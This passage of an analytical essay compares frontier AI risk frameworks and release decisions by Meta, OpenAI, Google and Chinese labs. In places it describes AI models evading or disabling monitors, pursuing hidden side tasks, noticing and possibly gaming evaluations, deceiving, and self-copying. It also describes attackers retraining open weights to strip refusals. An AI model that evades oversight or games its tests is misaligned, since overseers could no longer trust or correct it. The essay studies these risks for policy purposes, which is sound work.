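Meta described the new wording as replacing "uniquely enable" in both the high and critical tiers. The high tier changed less than this description suggests, because version 1.1 already used significant uplift there, and a model that gives significant uplift will usually be a material factor. The new high tier does include the contained version of Larch, which the old one did not, because a model that uniquely enables a scenario also contributes substantially to it.

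The critical tier changed more, because a model can now enter it under either a development test or a deployment test. A model meets the development test if it could substantially contribute to a scenario while Meta is still training it or building software around it. For deployment, Meta kept the old requirement that the model uniquely enable a scenario, including the condition about the proposed context, and added a criterion for new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot estimate or bound.

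Meta gives a reason for restricting development when it describes the deployment route. To keep such a model from being stolen or misused, it would have to limit access to the weights so strictly that the limits would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which requires a broader team. Meta would stop development because it could not both protect the model and let enough people work on it. Version 1.1 had not explained why a danger that arises from *releasing* a model should interrupt work on it.

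The strength of this reason depends on whether developers need access to the weights. A company might let engineers start training runs and query the model through internal tools that prevent them from copying it. As these tools improve, Meta's reason for a halt becomes weaker. The development route does not depend on this reason, because there the danger comes from the development work itself.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework separated its tiers by how much the model contributed to the harm. Version 2 separates them partly by whether the harm can happen during development. A model that contributes substantially to a harm is rated high if the harm requires deployment, and critical if the harm can happen during development. If Larch could help attackers only once they had access to it, it would be rated high. If it could break out of a test environment and attack another company's network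 during training, it would be rated critical, even if it were no better at hacking. The older distinction between helping with a harm and being essential to it now applies only to harms that require deployment.

As a result, a model can now become critical even if no one proposes to release it. For chemical and biological risks, Meta lists theft of the weights, internal use and the model's own autonomy as ways a model might contribute to a scenario before full deployment. Meta also added loss of control to the framework and defined two outcomes that could begin inside the company. In one, Meta can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, for instance because models improve faster than staff can test them. In the other, it can no longer monitor a model in operation because the model disables its monitors or learns to evade them. These additions address the Center for AI Policy's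 complaint about misuse, though Meta may not have made them in response to it.

Counting theft as a danger of development makes the high and critical tiers harder to distinguish. Meta assigns tiers before it considers safeguards. If it also ignored its own security, almost any model in the high tier for biological risk would qualify as critical, because someone could steal the weights partway through training and use them. Meta must be assuming some ordinary level of security when it judges the danger during development, but it does not specify that level.

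### Was version 2 a retreat?

Removing the word "Stop" was a retreat in one respect. Meta dropped the four-step process, along with the explicit promise to pause as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario. In its place, the table of tiers allows development whenever catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase the table does not define.

Under the stricter condition in the main text, Meta promises to continue developing a critical model only if it has completed its risk assessments and has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This goes further than identifying mitigations, and in practice would require Meta to pause development while it did this work. Meta's development threshold may now be wider and either stricter or looser than before, depending on whether Meta follows the text or the table.

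The cyber scenarios also became easier to meet. In 2025 the target was a fully patched network with state-of-the-art protection. In version 2 the target needs only the security typical of its kind, which is more realistic because many potential targets fall short of best practice. Meta widened its definition of frontier AI too. The earlier glossary covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones available, though the introduction also mentioned models that matched them. Version 2 covers any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and smaller models likely to be unusually capable in one of the risk areas.

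Meta also changed the comparison behind "net new". Under version 1.1, an outcome was net new only if people could not bring it about with existing tools, which by 2025 included other companies' AI models. Version 2 excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, so an outcome no longer drops off the list because rival models have made it feasible. Uplift studies, however, still include existing AI models in the baseline, so if a rival publishes a model as capable as Larch, the outcome stays on Meta's list while Larch's measured uplift falls. Meta does not explain how much weight that fall should carry when it decides whether Larch is a material factor.

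In its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called version 2 "more rigorous" and wrote that its standards apply to open models, controlled API access and closed models alike. Meta did not mention there that it had removed "Stop development". The change log lists the removal but gives no reasons for any of the changes, although Meta promises in the same document to publish a justification whenever it modifies the framework.

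Meta has since relied on the new wording for the high risk level. Before safeguards, it could not rule out high chemical and biological risk from Muse Wonder, a model released in October 2026, but it rated the risk remaining after safeguards moderate or lower, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Version 1.1 would arguably have allowed this release too, since its instruction for high-risk models was to reduce the risk to moderate. The new wording, "Deploy with mitigations," describes what Meta could do under either version more plainly than the old "Do not release" did.

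### Testing each kind of deployment

Version 2 defines five kinds of deployment, from internal use to open release. Meta assigns a cyber risk level to a model *in a given deployment scenario*, so one model can have several levels at once.

Testers give the model whatever help a user could give it in each scenario. For internal deployment and further development, they test the base model. For Meta's own apps and its API, they add tools and scaffolding, software that lets a model plan and carry out long tasks. For open weights, and for an API that lets customers fine-tune the model, they also fine-tune it to bring out its hacking ability, because attackers could do the same.

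The first round uses simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a single, lightly defended target to find hidden text. Meta scores them by pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the score stays below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the model moderate or lower for that scenario. If the score reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high and will not proceed with that deployment until it has run harder tests.

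The test is sensitive because a model gets ten attempts at a challenge and needs to succeed only once. A model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.87^10, or about 75%, of solving it at least once. This sensitivity is reasonable, since an attacker can also keep trying.

Here is how Larch might fare, with invented scores:

| Planned deployment | What testers use | Larch's score in its best category | Provisional result |
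|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use and further development | The base model | 55% | Moderate or lower |
| Meta's apps, or an API without fine-tuning | The model with tools and scaffolding | 70% | Moderate or lower |
| Open weights, or an API with fine-tuning | The model with tools, scaffolding and extra training | 85% | High until harder tests are complete |

Meta could offer Larch through its apps while keeping the weights private because of the results of the harder tests. Another reason open weights face a lower threshold in version 2 is that testers are likely to find more dangerous abilities in a model they are allowed to retrain. Meta applies the same logic when it tests its safeguards. For a closed release, it considers attackers who try to trick the model through the API. For open weights, it also considers attackers who continue training the model.

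In the harder tests, Larch would face realistic targets. To be rated high for network attacks, it would have to complete at least one break-in across a corporate-scale network in ten attempts, without setting off any alert from standard defences. For software flaws, it would have to produce working code that exploits a critical vulnerability in a popular program. A model that trips one alarm and still takes over the network would not meet this example of the threshold, though in a real company the alarm might come too late or go unanswered.

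Meta applies its lightest cyber test to further development, the stage at which a model can become critical in its own right. Meta's staff use models with tools, and Meta lists building scaffolding among the activities during which a model might contribute to a catastrophe. Testing only the base model could miss abilities that appear once engineers connect it to other software. Elsewhere, Meta commits to giving a model a suitable scaffold whenever it tests the model's ability to act as an agent, which would reduce the problem if its cyber testers also do this for internal models.

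Meta is more specific about what counts as enough mitigation for biological risks. One illustrative requirement is that a model refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals. A model could meet this standard while giving unsafe answers up to 60% of the time when testers use those tricks, although Meta says it may demand more of riskier models.

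Meta still publishes weights under these rules, although an open-weight version has no filters or monitoring as a backup. On 15 October 2026 it released an open-weight version of its Muse Spark model, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. A model reaches the first checkpoint if, for example, it can reliably complete software tasks that take a human professional two hours or more, or can carry out a hidden side task while doing its main job nearly as well as usual. Meta then gives it harder tests, such as tests of whether it can do research typical of a senior engineer at Meta or evade its monitors.

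These tests can show that a model substantially contributes to a scenario, but Meta relies on further threat modelling and safety cases to determine whether the model is high or critical risk. The cyber rules also have no score that marks a model as critical. For both risks, the decision to interrupt development depends on the judgement of the two executives who assign the tier, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

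## What happened when Meta applied its rules to the Muse models?

Meta released its Muse models between April and October 2026, under version 2 of its framework or a successor. They include Meta's first leading models to stay closed, and one large model whose weights Meta published about two months after launching it as a service. Meta had rated earlier models in the same line high risk before safeguards, which raises the question of how the open-weight model satisfied the release threshold.

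| Model (2026) | Access | Meta's rating before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | Meta AI app and website; private API preview | High in chemistry and biology; moderate or lower in cybersecurity and loss of control | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | Meta AI; API | High in chemistry and biology; high not ruled out in cybersecurity; moderate or lower in loss of control | Moderate or lower |
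| Muse Glimmer, August | Open weights | Moderate or lower, partly by inference | No separate rating |
| Muse Spark Open, October | Open weights | Not given in the announcement | "Met the thresholds" for release |
| Muse Wonder, October | API | High not ruled out in chemistry and biology | Moderate or lower |

### A closed model with a high rating

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, according to Axios, one day after the date on version 2 of its framework. It published its assessment, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on 28 April. Meta could not rule out from its tests that a public version without safeguards would materially contribute to its chemical and biological threat scenarios. It therefore rated the model high in that area, although it had not shown that Spark could help someone build a weapon.

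Some of those tests focused on bottlenecks, the steps that usually stop a real attacker. Meta compared Spark with three unnamed open-weight models. One did about as well as Spark, scoring 56% against Spark's 50% on biological threats and 53% against 67% on chemical threats, and both scored 92% on the practical side of carrying out an attack. The other two scored far lower. So even in April, at least one model that anyone could download was close to the one Meta had just rated high.

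In cybersecurity, Meta rated Spark moderate or lower, citing a large gap between the model's abilities and what Meta's scenarios required. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, Spark succeeded on 65% of single attempts, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It scored zero on CyScenarioBench, which has harder scenarios. That result probably mattered more to the rating, because Spark's puzzle scores had probably passed the 75% mark in at least one category. It solved 72% of Meta's own selection of puzzles in one attempt, and its success rate over ten attempts can only have been higher. Under version 2, passing that mark makes a model provisionally high until it has taken more realistic tests.

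Meta rated the risk of loss of control moderate or lower because Spark could not sustain long research projects and struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing its main job worse. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Spark noticed tests more often than any other model the group had examined, which complicates all these ratings. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities or was relevant to the launch. Meta acknowledged that behavioural tests alone cannot rule out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible.

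To reduce chemical and biological risk, Meta trained Spark to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor accounts over time. Spark refused or answered safely 98% of the time on BioTIER, above the 80% required in the framework's example. Meta tested the deployed system, so the 98% includes any effect of its own filters, which would not come with downloaded weights.

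The filters may not have contributed much, at least in cybersecurity. In Meta's tests, automated attackers got Spark to help with cyber misuse in 9.0% of attempts on the model alone and 8.2% of attempts on the model inside the Meta AI product. Most of the resistance came from training, which stays in the weights when they are released. That helps the case for an open release if the concern is people who only type prompts, but not if the concern is people who retrain the model.

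### Why Meta kept the weights

Searches turned up no interview in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, explained why the company had not published Spark's weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* quoted him only on Meta's "plans to open-source future versions". The Decoder's own explanation was that Meta's enormous spending on computing infrastructure and staff had to start paying for itself.

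The timing supports that explanation. According to Fortune (2026), Meta turned away from open models after it spent $14.3 billion in 2025 on a 49% stake in Scale AI, Wang's data company. This shift came well before Meta had a Muse model to rate. The rating would have made an open release hard to justify in April, but Meta already intended to sell access to its best model, so it had a reason to keep the weights private regardless of the rating.

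Wang also had two roles in the decision. He ran the laboratory that built Spark, and as Chief AI Officer he was one of the two executives who assign a model's risk tier and approve its deployment under version 2. In August, Meta announced that its independent directors would have authority over the safety criteria for future releases, as eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported. This is a stronger power than the general oversight that version 2 gave the board, but it does not let the directors decide each release.

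### Spark 1.1 and the jump in hacking scores

Meta treated even a change in how Spark reasoned as a reason for a new report. On 3 June it issued the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), a separate assessment of an extended-reasoning version that it was adding to Meta AI. It released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July with the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated the same day.

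The new version kept its high rating in chemistry and biology. Its scores on written tests of scientific knowledge barely changed, but it did better on some practical tasks. For example, its score on a test of getting past DNA suppliers' order screening rose from 54% to 63%.

The bigger change was in cybersecurity, where Meta could no longer rule out high risk. Spark 1.1 succeeded on 93% of single attempts at Cybench, up from 65%, and on 90% of attempts at Meta's own selection of puzzles, up from 72%. Its score rose from 44% to 59% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software.

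The model was still weak on harder tests. It scored 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 26%, and 0.8% on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 scored 14.8%. These averages aren't enough to determine its risk rating, because one of the framework's examples of high risk is a single complete and undetected break-in across ten attempts at a realistic network, which a model that almost always fails could still achieve. Meta's caution seems justified, given how fast scores on easier tests had risen in three months.

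Meta then lowered both risks to moderate through "mitigations tailored to the API deployment context". It refused a broad range of requests, deterred repeat offenders, and looked for suspicious patterns in each account's activity over time. It also used the API as an upper bound on the added risk from Spark 1.1 in any of its products, because the API gave customers the most freedom. That bound covers only closed products. Someone with the weights has more freedom than any API customer, and Meta has no account to monitor, so the July assessment cannot support an open release of the same model.

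### Muse Glimmer, the small open model

Meta went back to open weights on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good home computer. Meta made it by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. The safety assessment is in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card (the document that describes a published model) hosted by Unsloth, a company that adapts models for home use.

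According to the card, Glimmer fell outside the framework because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark and so did not count as "Frontier AI". Meta assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas. It directly tested the model only for chemical and biological risk. For cybersecurity and loss of control, it reasoned that a model less capable than the first Spark could not warrant a higher rating than Spark's.

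That inference is sound if Glimmer is weaker in every way that matters, which distillation makes likely but doesn't guarantee. It also relies on Spark's rating as a closed model. Version 2 requires Meta to retrain a model to bring out dangerous abilities before an open release. Glimmer was outside the framework, so Meta did not have to do this, and the card gives no scores for a version retrained in that way.

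Meta based its chemistry and biology assessment on a comparison with other open-weight models. Glimmer scored about the same as two models of its size, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and scored below Kimi K3, a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on all six tests. Meta concluded that Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This is almost purely a marginal-risk argument, and it is persuasive here because a malicious user with enough computing power to run Kimi K3 had little reason to prefer Glimmer. However, people without that power could now run Glimmer on a single machine.

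### On what assessment did Meta publish Spark's weights?

On the day it released Glimmer, Meta promised to publish the weights of its much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after that promise. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word).

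*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's team for PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, confirms that the open model builds on the August release of Spark 1.2. Meta gave the open model extra safety training so that it would resist misuse without external filters. It shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3, a later version.

In its announcement, Meta said it had evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It said detailed results were in the model card and a full evaluation report would be "available soon". The announcement does not give the model's rating before safeguards, identify the evidence that the risk was low enough for release, or mention any test in which Meta retrained the model to undo its safety training. Searches in the days after the release found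 no full report, although Meta may have published one since.

In Version 2, Meta promised to update a model's preparedness report "promptly" when the risk changes materially, and gave a move from closed deployment to open release as an example. It set no deadline, so publishing the report shortly after the weights would arguably comply. Meta took twenty days to publish its report on Spark 1.0. But a late report is riskier with an open model. If outside experts had found a serious error in the April report, Meta could have restricted Spark the same day, whereas an error in the assessment of Spark Open would be found after thousands of people had copies.

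It is also unclear whether the framework's new title refers to version 2, which is called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. No document with the new title has turned up. Meta may have renamed version 2, or it may have replaced it, perhaps to include the directors' new role. If Meta replaced it, the thresholds that Spark Open met may not be the ones described earlier.

If version 2 still applied, Meta could have reached its conclusion by finding that Spark 1.2 was only moderate risk without any safeguards. This seems unlikely, since both earlier versions of Spark were rated high risk in chemistry and biology, and under version 2 a model with minor modifications is presumed to keep the rating of the model it is based on. Meta could also have treated 1.2 as a new model and found it less dangerous, but a newer and stronger version would normally score higher on the same tests.

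Meta could also have found that the extra safety training was enough. Version 2 requires "strong additional evidence" that safeguards will withstand attack before a high-risk model goes outside the company. People who hold the weights can usually remove safety training cheaply, so Meta would have needed evidence that this training was unusually durable. Meta also made further training easy by supporting the model in its own fine-tuning software from the first day. Developers have ordinary uses for that software, but attackers can use it too.

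The remaining possibility is the argument Meta had used for Glimmer, that comparable models were already free to download. The figures Meta has published make this the most likely basis. Meta gave the same six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting to its own models and to Kimi K3:

| Test (% correct) | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kimi K3 (open) | Muse Glimmer (open) |
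|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Virology (VCT) | 49.7 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 37.0 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7 | 61.9 | 59.6 | 52.3 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3 | 88.0 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | 88.4 | 89.0 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP-Chem) | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.2 | 75.2 |

Kimi K3 beat the first Spark on three of the six tests and Spark 1.1 on two, and most of the gaps are small. If Meta's high rating for Spark was right, then Kimi K3 was also high-risk by the same standard, and it was already openly available before October. In that case, publishing another high-risk model added less risk than the rating alone would suggest.

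The comparison is limited because Meta ran these tests at different times and perhaps with different settings. The tests also leave out the practical tasks, such as evading DNA screening, on which Spark 1.1 improved, and they don't measure hacking, where Spark's rating had worsened. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported from Meta's own table that Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test against 85 for Kimi K3, but was ahead on a test of choosing and using tools. Programming skill is a rough guide to hacking skill, so these results give Meta's case some support, but much less than a direct comparison on CyScenarioBench would.

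Meta also adapted Spark Open to run on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. This weakened the protection that Tse and colleagues saw in the computing power the largest models need. The equipment is still expensive, and retraining the model takes far more of it, but a small criminal group could afford to run a version that someone else had already retrained.

### Did the threshold decide what Meta released?

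The most favorable interpretation for Meta is that its rules worked. It rated the first two versions of Spark high and did not release their weights. It gave a later version more safety training before releasing its weights, and took longer to do so than it had said it would. It still offers Muse Wonder, its strongest line, only through its API.

Commercial motives would have led to the same sequence of releases. Meta's most capable model is both its most dangerous and its most valuable, so a cautious company and a profit-seeking one would each keep Wonder closed and release an older model openly. By October, Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* reported that the open release came only days after Meta announced its newest closed model. eWeek described growing pressure from Chinese open-weight developers,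 and Zuckerberg was publicly arguing for wide distribution. In August, Meta had promised the release without publishing any assessment of what Spark 1.2 could do once outsiders retrained it.

Commercial strategy explains Meta's decision to keep Spark closed in April better than the rating does, because the change of strategy came first and no one at Meta appears to have cited the rating as the reason. The rating did affect the release of the closed models, because Meta had to build and test safeguards for them. A commercial motive in October would not show that Meta broke its rules, because a company can want to publish a model and also be right that publishing it is safe.

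At launch, Meta had not yet supplied all the evidence it had promised, and that evidence is needed to judge whether it relaxed its threshold. The announcement is compatible with a careful assessment, but also with one that relied almost entirely on the arrival of Kimi K3. A useful report would compare the biology and hacking scores of Spark Open and Kimi K3 after Meta had tried to retrain both models to do better in those areas. If the scores were similar, Meta could defend the release on the grounds that it added little marginal risk. If Spark Open scored much higher, Meta would have published a high-risk model under a rule meant to prevent that.

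## What tests do other developers set before releasing weights?

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark before publishing its evidence that releasing them was safe. OpenAI published its evidence and the weights of its two gpt-oss models on the same day, 5 August 2025. It had tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could, and it released the weights only after concluding that the resulting model was still below its High threshold. Google publishes narrower evidence for its open Gemma models, and two Chinese organisations did not write down a release rule specifically for weights until November 2026.

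### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open release since GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that they needed more safety tests. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters but fits on a single data-centre graphics chip, so an attacker could run it without a cluster of machines.

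OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the released version was below High in all three categories of the Preparedness Framework. That result means little on its own, because users can retrain an open model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI criticised earlier open releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. They set out to measure what gpt-oss could do after a determined attacker had modified it.

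OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training software, they made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused and lost little of its general ability. They then trained specialised versions for biology and for hacking. They left out the third category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far below the High threshold there and they doubted that extra training would change that.

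OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its own o3, a closed model it had rated below High, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It did not retrain the other open models in the same way, so the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

### What the retrained models could do

In biology, the retrained model did well on written knowledge and badly on working out why an experiment had failed.

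| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against the open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Within the margin of error |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (a strong expert); 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% (the median expert) | Below | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
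| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (a strong expert) | Below | Clearly ahead |

The retrained model scored one point better than o3 on the multiple-choice test and worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four tests of its own, and the model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1.

By SecureBio's measure, a retrained gpt-oss would have been a small advance on the best open model SecureBio had tested. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still working, and OpenAI's follow-up found them competitive with the retrained model. Those two releases had advanced the state of the art, which is partly why OpenAI could conclude that its own release was unlikely to advance it much.

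The hacking results were weaker. On professional-level puzzles the specialised model scored three points below o3, and neither could complete a simulated attack on a whole network without hints. Extra training helped little, because the model mostly failed in general ways, such as misjudging how long a command would take or stopping too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to reach a 75% chance of solving it. Meta's first warning threshold is also 75%, but within only ten attempts, though its puzzles may be easier. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make hundreds of attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably could not.

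OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training.

### How much the test can bear

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. For example, it based the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers no model could have seen in training.

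One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected was to drop the test on published procedures from the criteria for High because the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it to avoid leaving a gap. Requiring an extra test makes a High rating less likely, and gpt-oss fell short on this one. The new test gave the same result, so it is less likely that this decision alone settled the rating.

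Wallace and colleagues list other reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training data. That last omission may matter less than it seems, because halving the data evidently removed little biology knowledge. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, and the two did about equally well on biology tests once neither refused. Tse and colleagues cite later studies in which models trained on properly filtered data resisted retraining much better.

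A more basic limit is that the test measured only what OpenAI could do with its methods in August 2025. The weights will still be available when somebody has better methods, and OpenAI cannot undo the release. A wide margin below High would allow for later improvements, but OpenAI did not state how wide a margin it wanted. In biology the margin was probably small, because the retrained model was close to o3, and in July OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High.

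### Three thresholds from two levels

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent less than three weeks before gpt-oss. It was willing to sell a model that it treated as High in biology, with safeguards, while checking that nobody could raise an open model to the same level. It still sells models rated High. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both High in cybersecurity and below Critical, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

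OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical, which in effect give it three thresholds. It publishes weights only if the model stays below High after hostile retraining. It offers closed models at High, and recently one at Critical, once it judges the safeguards sufficient. Its halt to development applies only at Critical.

The limit on weights is a practice, not a written rule. The Preparedness Framework does not forbid publishing a High model's weights, and Wallace and colleagues describe their results as one contribution to a broader decision. But they warn that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and write that "to continue safe releases, new approaches will likely need to be developed". This suggests they saw no safe way to publish a High model with the methods of 2025.

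OpenAI and Meta also differ in how they treat safeguards when deciding whether to release weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests but did not count that training when it rated the worst case, because its own researchers had just removed it. The release depended on the model being too weak to do great harm. Meta's rules let it publish the weights of a high-risk model if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate, and it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training so that the model would resist misuse without filters. OpenAI's approach is safer if retraining is easy, but Meta's would allow more releases if someone found safety training that lasts.

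OpenAI has had few occasions to use its limit again. Later in 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that sort messages by whether they break a developer's rules, as Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* reported. They are versions of gpt-oss retrained for that job, so they gave attackers little that was not already public. Between late September and early November 2026, OpenAI's releases page listed only products, none of them open-weight models. OpenAI has not yet had to apply its limit on weights to a model that it badly wanted to publish and that came close to High.

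### What Google shows about Gemma

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties weight security to its critical capability levels, so an open Gemma model must stay below every level that requires such security. To show this, Google would have to publish test results for the dangerous capabilities in its framework, preferably from a version that testers had retrained as an attacker would.

Google DeepMind publishes little about testing Gemma 4 for hostile retraining or critical capability levels. Its *Gemma 4* presents scores on general skills, such as using software tools, for models that range from phone-sized to 31 billion parameters. A third-party summary, also titled *Gemma 4*, describes the safety section of the model card. Testers ran the models without filters and looked for violent or sexual content, hate speech and harassment. They found fewer policy violations than in Gemma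 3, and few needless refusals. The summary mentions no hostile retraining and no result for any critical capability level, but it is short and may have left them out. Google may also have run such tests without publishing them.

Those results matter to a business that wants a well-behaved assistant, but they describe the model as Google delivers it, which is the kind of evidence Wallace and colleagues criticised. An attacker may not even have to remove Gemma's safety training. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists each model in a version tuned to follow instructions and a pre-trained version from before that tuning. Pre-trained models normally have little or no training in refusing requests.

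Size is becoming a poor guide to a model's abilities, though Google can reply that Gemma models are small and much weaker than Gemini, its closed line. The Decoder reported that Gemma 4 31B scored 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while gpt-oss-120b scored 76.2%. The questions do not test for dangerous abilities, but a model that beats gpt-oss on them is strong enough to deserve the test that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. Other companies also rely on Google's judgement. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, it argued that the model was no more dangerous than Gemma and others of its size, so a mistake about Gemma could affect Meta's decision.

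### Green, yellow and red in China

Leading Chinese developers often publish weights. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which reached version 2.0 in July 2026. The framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable outcomes in each area of risk, such as hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Developers may deploy a model in the green zone with standard measures. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and authorisation, and one in the red zone calls for extraordinary steps such as restrictions on development and deployment.

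Yet in the yellow zone, where it matters most, the framework was built around closed services. Its safeguards there are identity checks on users, filters on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where a model runs, all of which require the developer to stay in control of the model. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Concordia, make the same criticism and wrote their open-weight framework of November 2026 as a companion to fill the gap. They add that thresholds specific to open weights "have not yet been articulated".

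Their version gives each zone a new meaning for weights:

- Green: the developer may publish the weights, provided that the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for versions that others have uncensored or maliciously retrained.
- Yellow: the developer may make only a restricted or staged release.
- Red: the developer suspends the release until it has reassessed the model.

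Larch, the imaginary hacking model, could not be rated green however reliably it refused, because people could remove the refusals. The Chinese companion and OpenAI's practice are consistent on this point. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing with hostile retraining necessary before an open release. They expect developers to consider attackers at four levels of skill and resources, from ordinary users with published tricks to groups as well equipped as the developer.

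Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh three sources of risk (where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do) against society's ability to withstand the harm, but they don't say how much capability is too much. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them. That makes sense for a service that a company can offer country by country, but published weights reach every country at once. The sensible standard for weights would be the ability of the least prepared society that could suffer the harm to withstand it, but the framework does not propose this.

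A second weakness is how they scale testing. They call for the most intensive tests and an outside audit for models that exceed the best closed ones, but only lighter measures for models well below them. The best closed models now include some that OpenAI rates Critical. A model could be well below those and still be High, so the lighter measures would miss the models that OpenAI's test was designed to catch.

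### Applying the zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its zones to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It reported that no model it tested crossed a red line, and that none crossed a yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Several reasoning models were in the yellow zone for copying themselves or for deception, and most models were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February.

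If developers applied those ratings to the November 2026 table, the persuasion ratings alone would disqualify most of the tested models from full weight release. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework by then. Either the yellow line for persuasion is too low to govern releases, or developers have been publishing weights that should be withheld under a cautious reading of the Chinese rules. The two documents come from different versions of the framework, so a new assessment might place the models differently.

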